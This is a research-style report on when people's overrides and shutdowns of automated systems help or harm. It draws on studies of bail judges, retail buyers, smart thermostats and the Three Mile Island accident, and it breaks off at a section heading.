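# Human override and shutdown of automated systems: evidence of harm, causes and remedies

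## What an override is and when it does harm

An automated system is a machine or program that makes decisions or acts without a person choosing each step. Examples include autopilots, thermostats and software that recommends bail decisions to judges. Most have a human supervisor, who can usually reject a decision, take over the work or switch the system off. Supervisors have this power because automated systems fail, but they also use it when the system is working well, and then they lose some of the system's benefit.

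This report distinguishes between overrides, shutdowns and bypasses. In an override, a person replaces or cancels one decision or action of an automated system, as when a householder turns the heating up two degrees for the evening and lets the thermostat's programme resume in the morning. A shutdown switches the system off, so all its later actions are lost too. For example, if the owner of a robot lawnmower turns it off in June because it missed a corner, it will not mow in July either. A bypass disables a protective device while the machine it guards keeps running, as when someone tapes down the door switch of a tumble dryer so that the drum turns with the door open.

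European Union law draws the same line between override and shutdown. The AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A separate clause requires that they can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and that the system then halts in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when an aircraft is in flight. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) likewise lists override and shutdown among the capabilities a robot must offer, and says that neither may cause inadvertent harm to crew or vehicle.

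The engineering term for a bypass is "defeat". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses it for interlocks, the devices that keep a machine's hazardous parts from running, generally for as long as a guard is open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), a final draft standard, applies the term to any reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlock inoperative or gets round it. Those objects include keys, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. Unlike a shutdown, which at least stops the machine, a bypass leaves it running without the interlock's protection.

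Any of these overrides is harmful if it leaves the result worse than the system alone would have, judged by the system's own purpose. If the thermostat is there to save fuel, turning it up by two degrees is harmful by this measure, even though the householder is warmer. Whether saving fuel was the right purpose is a separate question.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for how people go wrong with automation comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, a review of theory, experiments and accidents. It has four terms:

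- **Use** is the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation. Switching a system off is therefore part of normal use.
- **Misuse** is over-reliance: accepting what an automated system does when it is wrong.
- **Disuse** is the neglect or underuse of automation.
- **Abuse** is the work of designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the machine.

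Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse mainly to false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when the danger is rare. Suppose a dangerous condition is present in one check out of 1,000, and a detector always catches it but also sounds in 1% of safe checks. In 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but will still miss the real event. Parasuraman and Riley also held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so designers and managers can share the blame for an operator's bad decision. The terms are still in use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents with AI systems that act for their users, uses "misuse and disuse" for what follows when reliance goes wrong.

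Harmful overrides are a form of disuse, which also includes never turning a system on. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defines disuse more precisely as failing to rely on an automated aid when relying on it would bring the larger gain or the smaller loss. By this definition, switching off a system that was about to do worse than its operator is not disuse.

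### The claim and the comparison it needs

The strong form of the claim examined here is that people who override automated systems or switch them off are a recurring cause of failure in joint work with machines. Lee and See (2004) come close to this claim in *Trust in Automation*. They cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits, and they warn that poor partnerships between people and automation will have worse consequences as automation spreads. But the same passage also gives cases in which people failed to step in. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. More examples of either kind could be found, but counting them would not show whether the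 claim is true.

Laboratory work gives the claim firmer support, because the experimenter knows the right answers. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for roughly three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. After each answer, they saw whether a computer program had detected a soldier. At the end, they chose whether their own decisions or the program's would count towards a reward of $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among those who had just learned that the program had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. Later writers call this preference for human judgement over a better-performing algorithm "algorithm aversion". This is a very clear case of disuse, but the students were choosing whose decisions to back with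 a few dollars at stake, rather than stepping in to change one decision in the middle of a job.

Whether an override did harm depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the system had been left alone. Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot observe this because the override prevents it from happening. For example, a driver might take the wheel from an automated car and scrape a kerb. If the car was about to brake safely, the override did harm, but if it was about to hit a cyclist, the override prevented something much worse. The result alone therefore does not show whether the override was right.

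Court data can show what followed some overrides but not others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signature or demand cash bail. In randomly selected cases, the judge also saw a recommendation computed from risk scores. The judge departed from the recommendation in 232 of 948 such cases. In 162 of these, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge asked only for a signature, so researchers could observe what the person then did. In the other 70, the judge demanded cash where the recommendation was a signature, and nobody can know how those people would have behaved if released on a signature. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

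Randomisation solves part of this problem. The researchers don't know what share of all arrested people would have behaved well if released on a signature alone. But chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, so that share is the same in both groups, apart from sampling error, and it cancels out when they subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They can therefore measure how much the recommendation changed the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself. They can compute only a range for the algorithm acting alone, which the trial never tested. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. A researcher who assumed the algorithm was always right would have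 counted all 232 departures from it as human errors.

Simulation can also estimate what would have happened without the override. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) analysed 6.1 million miles that the company's automated cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. To simulate the few seconds after a takeover, the researchers fed the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data to the software version it had been running. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they replaced that path with a model of how a human would have braked or swerved, since a following driver reacts to what the car in front does. The simulations produced contact in 29 cases, less than 0.1% of the takeovers.

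Waymo counted every exit from automated mode as a disengagement, and only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety, so these figures don't show that 999 of every 1,000 takeovers were pointless. Nor is a takeover that prevented nothing necessarily harmful, because harm requires a worse result than the car would have reached on its own. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo built the models of other road users itself, and each model gives a single response where real drivers vary. The 29 contacts provide an estimate of the errors that operators corrected, but judging overrides also requires a count of the times takeovers made good driving worse, which the contacts don't provide.

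### The break-even rule

The two counts fit into a short formula. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that people correct, and *f* the share of its right decisions that they spoil. Let *B* be the gain from each correction and *C* the loss from each spoiled decision. Overrides help, on balance, when

*e · h · B > (1 − e) · f · C*

The left side covers the system's wrong answers that people fix, and the right side covers its correct answers that people replace with wrong ones. An override that replaces one wrong answer with another equally bad one appears on neither side.

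Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% of them wrong. Its supervisors correct half of its errors (*h* = 50%) and spoil 8% of its right decisions (*f* = 8%). They correct 50 of the 100 errors but spoil 72 of the 900 right decisions, which leaves 878 right decisions, compared with 900 if the system had run alone. If a correction gains as much as a spoiled decision loses, these supervisors do harm. They are far more likely to step in when the system is wrong than when it is right, but there are nine times as many right decisions to spoil as errors to correct.

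Now let the engineers cut the error rate to 1% while the supervisors keep their habits.

| System's error rate | Errors mended | Right decisions spoiled | Right with overrides | Right without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 72 | 878 | 900 |
| 1% | 5 | 79 | 916 | 990 |

The net loss from overrides rises from 22 decisions to 74. The better system makes 90 more right decisions than the old one, but after overrides the gain is only 38. With these values of *h* and *f*, and equal stakes, overrides do more good than harm only when the system's error rate is above about 14%.

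Dzindolet and colleagues report mixed results on whether habits stay the same. Some experimenters found that people relied more on a more reliable system, as they should. In Dzindolet and colleagues' own study, participants learned early on that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, but its reliability made no difference to how much they relied on it.

That study also gives rough values for the formula. Here the participants saw the aid's verdict before they answered, and they erred with a probability of .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse was the greater tendency, which is correct for a single slide, but the total effect depends on how accurate the aid is. With *h* at 73% and *f* at 13%, people using the 60% aid would correct 292 errors in 1,000 answers and change 78 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 214. With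 the 90% aid they would correct 73 errors and change 117 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 856 right answers compared with 900 for the aid alone. These figures are approximate, because the two probabilities are averages over all three aids and come from a statistical measure of discrimination, not a plain count of mistakes. Even so, people who tend to over-rely on a system can do more harm by disuse if the system is accurate enough.

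Whether overrides do more good than harm also depends on the stakes. Suppose each correction prevents ten times as much harm as a spoiled decision causes, as when a missed intervention means an injury and a needless one means a short delay. In the system with 10% errors, the 50 corrections then count for 500 and the 72 spoiled decisions still for 72, so the same supervisors now do more good than harm. At a 1% error rate, however, the five corrections count for 50 against 79, and overrides still do net harm. To break even, a correction would have to prevent about 16 times as much harm as a spoiled decision causes. On this accounting, high stakes alone don't justify an override power. The justification has to compare how much harm corrections prevent with how much spoiled decisions cause, because sometimes the spoiled decision injures somebody.

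A shutdown requires a larger *C* because it loses every right decision the system would have made until someone turns it back on, except those that people manage to make by hand in the meantime. The benefit of correcting one error has to outweigh that whole loss.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used similar reasoning earlier, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. Their criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect faults also weighs misses and false alarms by their good and bad consequences and by the prior probability of a fault. Automated methods can also do the overriding. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took the most frequent of 16 answers that an AI model gave to a competition-mathematics question, and let other methods overrule it. They call it a rescue when the override corrects a wrong answer and a regression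 when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases.

Their results show why the net figure alone can mislead. One method had the model write eight programs to solve the question and overruled the original answer when enough of them agreed on another. Requiring five to agree produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases, while requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. The net gains were similar, at 2.15 and 2.59 percentage points, but only the looser rule overturned correct answers. Ma and Zhang also point out that a stricter rule can reduce regressions by producing fewer overrides, without making them more reliable. Restricting human overrides raises the same problem, since a restriction that lowers *f* may also lower *h*.

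The literature offers four competing views on what to do about overrides. Some researchers would limit them, citing evidence such as that in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people typically misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. Others argue that people who override a system draw on knowledge it lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) supports this view with call workers who overrode a risk score more often when the score they saw was badly miscalculated. Many safety engineers blame the machine's design, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), an amendment to the interlock standard, attributes opportunities to defeat interlocks mainly to design shortcomings. Still others hold that people must keep the power to stop a machine even where using it does more harm than it prevents on average, a position close to the stop-button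 clause in the text that the European Commission publishes.

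## The case against overrides: courts, shops and homes

Discretion is a person's permission to depart from what a system recommends or does. The best evidence for limiting it comes from studies of bail judges and of buyers at a car-parts retailer, in which researchers estimated what the system would have achieved alone. Studies of hiring and of home thermostats add less direct evidence. All the data date from before April 2020, and the systems were simpler than those of 2026. The bail algorithm added up points for a list of risk factors, and the thermostats in the earlier of the two energy studies mostly followed a schedule their owners had entered.

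### Bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Bail judges decide whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail until trial. The law in this city directs them to release most people and to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

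Before deciding, the judge receives a report with two risk scores, one for each kind of misconduct, and a recommendation. The algorithm computes the scores from facts such as the person's age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommends jail for the 16% of cases with the highest score for new crime. Judges may depart from the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

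Comparing misconduct rates is not enough to show whether these overrides helped. Suppose one judge releases 70 of every 100 people and another releases 95. The stricter judge will probably see less misconduct among the people she releases because she keeps more of the risky ones in jail, even if she is no better than her colleague at telling who is risky.

Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 people, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had also released 80, namely the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The measure for each judge *j* is

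*Δ(j) = M(j) − A(R(j))*

Here *R(j)* is the share of people the judge released and *M(j)* is the misconduct rate among them. *A(R(j))* is what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share. A positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who ranks people by risk in the same order as the algorithm, and overrides it only because she is stricter or more lenient, scores zero.

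Court records contain *M(j)* but not *A(R(j))*. Some of the 80 people whom the algorithm would have released are people whom the judge jailed, and nobody can miss a court date while in jail. This is the selective labels problem again, and the researchers used chance to get round it, in four steps:

1. The court runs day and night with judges on a rota, so within a given shift and period it is close to chance which judge a person gets. Angelova and colleagues checked that the defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ from judge to judge. Each judge therefore faced roughly the same mix of people.
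2. They took everyone whose risk score fell below some cutoff, which is the group the algorithm would release if its designers set the threshold there. Judges differed in how many of this group they released. If one judge had released all of them, that judge's records would show the misconduct rate of the whole group, and because chance had dealt out the cases, the same rate would hold for every other judge's share of the group.
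3. Few judges released everyone in a group, so the researchers plotted each judge as a point on a graph, with the share released along the bottom and the misconduct rate among those released up the side. They fitted a straight line through the points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. For the people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the answer was 13.8%. For all defendants together it was 14.7%.
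4. They repeated this for a series of cutoffs that covered the judges' actual release rates, which ran from just above 70% to over 95%. This gave them a figure for the algorithm to set beside each judge's own.

Without random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Step 3 is the weak point, because the true relationship may not be a straight line. To test this, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and allowed for the best and worst cases among the people who remained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

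The main estimate was 90%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates, or 15% of the mean. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than a lottery, which would release people with an average misconduct rate of 14.7% however many it released. That share is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 40% or close to 100%.

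The same figures show that the judges' choices achieved little. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those went on to miss court or be arrested again, or about 13 of every 100 defendants. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 15 or so would have done so. They therefore jailed 17 people to prevent misconduct by one or two, which implies that roughly 9% of those jailed would have committed misconduct if released, a lower rate than among the people who went home. The margin of error on the 9% is wide, but if judges could pick out risky people, the rate would be higher among those they jailed. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the algorithm could have prevented about 300 offences a year without jailing more people.

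This seems to conflict with the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge. But they assessed that algorithm at its own level of strictness, and most of its errors were needless demands for cash bail. The same-release-rate method ignores strictness and tests only whether an algorithm is better than a judge at ranking people by risk, so it would not detect an algorithm that jails too many of them. An algorithm could easily rank people well and still have a badly chosen threshold. The remedy then is to move the threshold, and case-by-case overrides would be a poor substitute.

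### What the better judges did

One judge in ten did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so this was not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups because the estimates were too noisy to grade individuals reliably. They defined the "high-skill" group generously, including any judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. Its members' misconduct rates averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other group's averaged 3.5 points above.

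Years of experience, sex, race, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The better judges did not override less often, and at every level of risk score the two groups released nearly the same share of people.

The difference appears to come from private information, meaning facts that a judge has and the algorithm does not. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model for each group that predicted its decisions using only the facts the algorithm used. The two models performed about equally, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own habits, so whatever else they considered helped them. The other judges did worse than their model and would have improved by applying their usual rules without exceptions.

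Most of this extra information was on paper. Judges in this city generally decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearing usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained details that the algorithm ignored, such as the person's address, a description of the charges and any warnings from the pretrial services officer. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong sign of risk. They were more lenient than the better judges towards people with a warning on file, such as one about a threat to others, although these warnings did predict misconduct.

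The weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail, which requires a guess about what a defendant can afford. The better judges more often released people on conditions such as supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

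Unrelated events also swayed the weaker judges. After they handled the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely changed after such cases. Usually a different judge had released the arrested person, and the case contained almost no information about the defendants who came next. Across all the judges, the extra detentions produced no detectable fall in the misconduct rate among those released.

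These findings support limiting overrides by most of the judges, but not applying the same limit to every judge. A ban on overrides would have improved the average decision but made the best judges' decisions worse. Exempting only the best judges would also be hard, because the data are better evidence that such a group exists than of which judges belong to it.

A more advanced algorithm would probably have strengthened the case for limits. Angelova and colleagues also tested, on the same facts, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. It cut misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points on average, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%, consistent with the break-even rule.

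### Car parts and hiring

In shops, researchers can compare overriding a computer with obeying it, because a retailer can follow its staff in one branch and the computer in another. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, two business-school professors, arranged this with an American retailer of replacement car parts and published the results in 2020. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from Kushwaha's own university, describes the retailer's problem. Demand for any one part is low, so the wrong part can sit on a shelf for a year. But a driver whose car has broken down will not wait for a back order, so the retailer usually loses the sale if it doesn't have the part in stock.

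The retailer had built a tool that forecast demand for each product in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The tool flagged weak products for removal, but the company's buyers, who decide what the stores stock, kept more than half of them.

For twelve months, the retailer then followed the tool's decisions in 15% of stores and the buyers' decisions in the other 85%. Kesavan and Kushwaha assigned the stores at random, separately for each product. The same oil filter might therefore stay on the shelf in one town because a buyer wanted it there and be removed in the next because the tool had flagged it. Unlike the bail study, this one did not rely on extrapolation to estimate unseen outcomes, because the retailer had sales records from both groups of stores.

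Stores that followed the buyers made 5.77% less profit than stores that followed the tool. The buyers had kept products that were not worth the shelf space.

The buyers' overrides did, however, raise profit by more than 23% on parts in the growth stage, which had recently come to market. Their losses came from mature and declining products, which made up the great majority of the range and so dominated the average. Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the gain on new parts to information from suppliers, which the buyers could use when the tool had no sales history to learn from. Repairs during a car's warranty period go through dealers, who get their parts from the original manufacturers. Those manufacturers also supply the retailer, and they know which new parts are selling. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers constantly exchange this kind of news.

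The evidence therefore favours limiting discretion for old products and keeping it for new ones. Old and new products are much easier to tell apart than good and bad judges, because a company knows how long each product has been on sale. If the researchers had reported only the average of 5.77%, a manager might reasonably have taken all discretion away from the buyers and lost the gain on new parts. The effect sizes come from one retailer in an unusual trade, and other firms may find a different balance. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, managers supervise a pricing algorithm, and Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to measure how the managers' interventions affected sales and profit.

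Evidence from hiring also counts against overrides, though less directly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied managers who could hire against the results of a job test. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who overrode the test more often made worse hires overall. If managers had mostly been acting on good private information, those who overrode more should have made better hires.

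However, this finding compares managers who may differ in other ways. For example, a manager who struggles to attract good applicants might make more exceptions and also end up with weaker staff. The bail study is another reason for caution, because the frequency of overrides there did not distinguish good judges from bad ones. An employer deciding which managers to restrict would do better to look at how their exceptions turned out than to count them.

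### Thermostats

Smart thermostats let people schedule temperatures for each hour of the week and change them from a phone. Manufacturers have advertised savings of 10% to 23% on heating and cooling. Engineers in California predicted more modest savings, equivalent to 1.3% of total electricity use and 4.0% of total natural gas use in the homes later studied. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) tested these predictions with two randomised experiments.

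The experiments covered 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a free thermostat. A random half were offered one with professional installation, and 73% of them ended up with a working device. The other half kept their old thermostats. The researchers tracked energy use from July 2012 to December 2013, collecting more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings. Because some households turned the device down, the researchers estimated its effect using the random offer rather than each household's decision.

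The new thermostats produced no detectable energy saving. Electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The gas result is precise enough to rule out the 4.0% saving that engineers predicted. The electricity result has a margin of error of nearly 4% of average use in either direction, so it cannot rule out a saving of 1.3%. On 18 days when the utility asked customers to cut back, however, homes with the new thermostat used about 4% less electricity than the others.

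Brandon and colleagues then looked for a reason in a log of nearly four million events from 372 of the homes, recorded between July 2012 and January 2013. The events include every change in the heating and cooling system, not just overrides. People did program their thermostats, usually on the day of installation. Their scheduled settings averaged about 64°F for heating and 79°F for cooling, both of which use less energy than the settings the US Department of Energy recommends. But the households overrode these schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy.

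The experiments do not prove that overrides cancelled out the savings, because only the offer of a thermostat was random, not the decision to override it. To test the idea, Brandon and colleagues grouped the Northern Californian homes by how their owners behaved and compared each group's gas use with that of the homes without the device. Owners who scheduled more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas, and the top tenth used 19% less, which is in the range that manufacturers had promised. But people who program their heating carefully may be thrifty in other ways too, and the researchers warn against reading these differences as causal.

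The same exercise gives mixed support to the idea that overrides were to blame. Homes that seldom overrode their schedules did not use detectably less gas than homes without the device, as they should have if overrides were the problem. But the 10% of homes with the most frequent overrides used about 32% more gas than homes without the device. If overrides caused the damage, it may have come largely from a few households, while most people's adjustments had little effect.

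A later experiment found that an energy-saving system can keep most of its benefit even when people can override it. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied homes in Ontario, Canada, in the summer of 2019, when the peak electricity price applied from 11 am to 5 pm on weekdays. The thermostat maker Ecobee had introduced a feature that cools the house slightly before the peak hours and then lets it warm by 1 to 4°F during them, depending on the customer's settings. The company encouraged 1,319 of the 2,133 households in the study, chosen at random, to sign up.

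Among the households that activated the feature because of this encouragement, air conditioners ran for 7.3 fewer minutes in each peak hour, an 88% cut from the 8.25 minutes in comparable homes without it. This reduction includes the effect of any overrides. Blonz and colleagues found overrides during peak hours on only about 5% of summer days across all the homes, including those without the feature.

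When someone overrode the feature, the estimated cut in running time fell from 7.3 minutes an hour to 0.8, although there were too few such hours to measure the difference precisely. But overrides on these thermostats normally expire at the next scheduled temperature, so the feature soon resumed. Even if every override had cancelled a whole day's saving, an override rate of 5% would have reduced the total saving by only about a twentieth.

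Few households switched the feature off altogether. Of the 1,151 that signed up for Ecobee's package of energy-saving features, 76 later moved the control to its lowest setting, which disables this feature, and another 100 had chosen that setting from the start. Blonz and colleagues infer from this that the savings would last into later summers. However, their records of the settings run only from August 2019 to January 2020, and few Canadians have a reason to turn off an air-conditioning feature in winter, so records from a second hot summer would be a better test.

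The two studies differ too much to compare 1.7 overrides a day directly with 5% of days. The Californian figure covers all hours, and heating as well as cooling. The Canadian one covers six hours on weekdays, and leaves out days when someone had fixed the temperature by hand before the peak began. The Canadian households had also used their thermostats for at least a year, and had a price incentive to leave the feature alone. Only 367 of the 1,319 encouraged households activated the feature, and these may have been unusually willing to put up with some heat.

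People were also overriding different things. In California they rejected schedules they had set themselves, often when they were at home and uncomfortable. The Canadian feature worked in the middle of the day, when many houses were empty and overrides were therefore less likely. Blonz and colleagues found savings in all types of household, but detected extra discomfort only in the third that were most often at home. For most of these families, the automation saved energy that had been cooling an empty house.

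### When the person wants something else

Each of these studies judges overrides by a single measure, such as misconduct, profit or energy use, but the people who override a system may want something that the measure leaves out. A householder who turns up the heating, for example, usually does so because she is cold and willing to pay to be warmer, not because she has miscalculated her gas bill.

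This objection has most force in the home. Harm is judged by the system's own purpose, and saving energy may not be a thermostat's only purpose. Brandon and colleagues describe the devices as making heating both more efficient and easier to adjust. They conclude that wanting comfort explains much of what people did with their schedules and overrides better than wanting to save energy does. On that view, the engineers' predictions failed because the engineers assumed that people wanted only more efficient heating, and not easier adjustment as well.

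The Canadian data support this reading. Blonz and colleagues measured discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual setting for that hour, counted only when motion sensors detected someone at home. The gap grew quickly in the minutes before an override and shrank afterwards, so people were generally reacting to a real change in the room. The feature saved a household only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, and it would be hard to call someone irrational for giving that up on a hot afternoon.

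But utilities also have an interest in the result. Blonz and colleagues estimate that 100,000 free thermostats with this feature would cut Ontario's demand by 8 to 11 megawatts in the late afternoon of an average summer day, about a quarter of the capacity of a small power plant built for peak demand. In the United States, 170 energy providers were subsidising smart thermostats by 2019, according to Environmental Protection Agency figures cited by Brandon and colleagues. A utility that pays for a device to reduce demand loses that benefit when customers override it, even if every customer is happy with the result, so whether these overrides are harmful depends on whether the thermostat is meant to serve the household or the utility.

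The objection is weaker at the car-parts retailer, because the buyers work for the company and the company's aim is profit. They could still have been right about something that would not show up in twelve months of accounts. For example, a driver who can't find a part and goes to a competitor may not come back for the next one, and that loss could take years to appear. This would be a reason to measure profit over a longer period, but it would not excuse buyers who kept a product out of habit or rejected good advice out of algorithm aversion.

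This defence is weakest for bail judges, since the law in the city requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether the judges might have had other aims, such as caring more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% without the weighting.

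The judges who predicted misconduct poorly cannot have been trading accuracy for fairness, because they were generally less fair too. The researchers compared how often judges released white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, so overrides did make some judges' decisions fairer, but these tended to be the judges who predicted misconduct well. Leniency towards certain defendants, such as the young or those facing minor charges, does not seem to explain the results either. When Angelova and colleagues examined defendants separately by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

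These checks leave some aims untested. A new arrest does not prove a new crime, and a judge who discounts arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood would look inaccurate by this measure even if she were right about who was dangerous. The comparison also takes each judge's release rate as given, so it does not address how many people should be in jail before trial. And it depends on bail law being narrow. A judge who passes sentence may lawfully weigh several aims, so an algorithm that predicts only one of them is not a fair standard for her overrides.

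## Safety systems switched off by their operators

The studies of judges, buyers and householders estimated the average effect of many overrides. In a power station or on a railway, a single override can cause a disaster. Accident investigators can often work out what the automatic system would have done if people had left it alone, because that depends on physical quantities such as how fast water leaks from a pipe or how far a train travels before it stops. These are easier to calculate than whether a person in jail would have turned up in court.

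### Three Mile Island, 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania used water under high pressure to carry heat from its uranium fuel to steam generators, where the heat boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's water circuit, held water with a cushion of steam above it. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole circuit held.

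Just after 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. Within seconds, the plant's automatic systems shut down the turbine and, as heat built up in the reactor's water, opened a relief valve on top of the pressuriser to lower the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump failed, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel continued to produce heat, at first about 6% of the normal amount, so the core still needed cooling.

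The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost water through it for two hours and 22 minutes. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

After two minutes, the falling pressure automatically started two large emergency cooling pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor circuit. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

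The operator did this because the water level in the pressuriser was rising fast, and he concluded that the pumps were adding too much water. Operators had learned to avoid "going solid", which means filling the whole circuit with water and leaving no steam cushion. Water, unlike steam, hardly compresses, so pressure in a solid system is difficult to control and can damage the equipment.

The water level in the pressuriser was a poor guide because the leak was at the top. At first, the level rose because pumps were adding water and the water already in the circuit was expanding as it heated. About five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so far that water in the reactor began to boil. The steam bubbles pushed more water up into the pressuriser, so the level kept rising while the core was losing its cover. Similarly, when someone opens a shaken bottle of lemonade,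 the liquid climbs the neck even though the bottle is emptying. The operators, still worried about having too much water, began to drain some through another pipe.

Other instruments pointed to a leak. The drainpipe from the relief valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But slight leaks had kept this pipe hot before the accident, and the shift supervisor attributed the reading to heat left over from when the valve first opened. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The operators couldn't silence the unimportant ones, and one operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

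Soon after 5 am, the four main pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake, because they were now pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared that the shaking would break the pumps or the pipes, so they switched the pumps off too. They closed a backup valve at 6:22 am, which stopped the leak, but they did not restore the full emergency flow for almost another hour. By then, much of the core had been out of the water long enough to suffer severe damage.

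The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Almost all the radioactive iodine released from the fuel stayed inside the plant, but the commission put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, even if the owners could repair the reactor. It found that, despite the stuck valve, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not cut the emergency flow.

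A rough calculation supports this finding. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the stuck valve and the pipe the operators were using to drain the system, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps had been supplying about three times that much. Full flow would have kept the pressure higher and made the leak faster, but the margin was wide, so cutting the flow was a harmful override.

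### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

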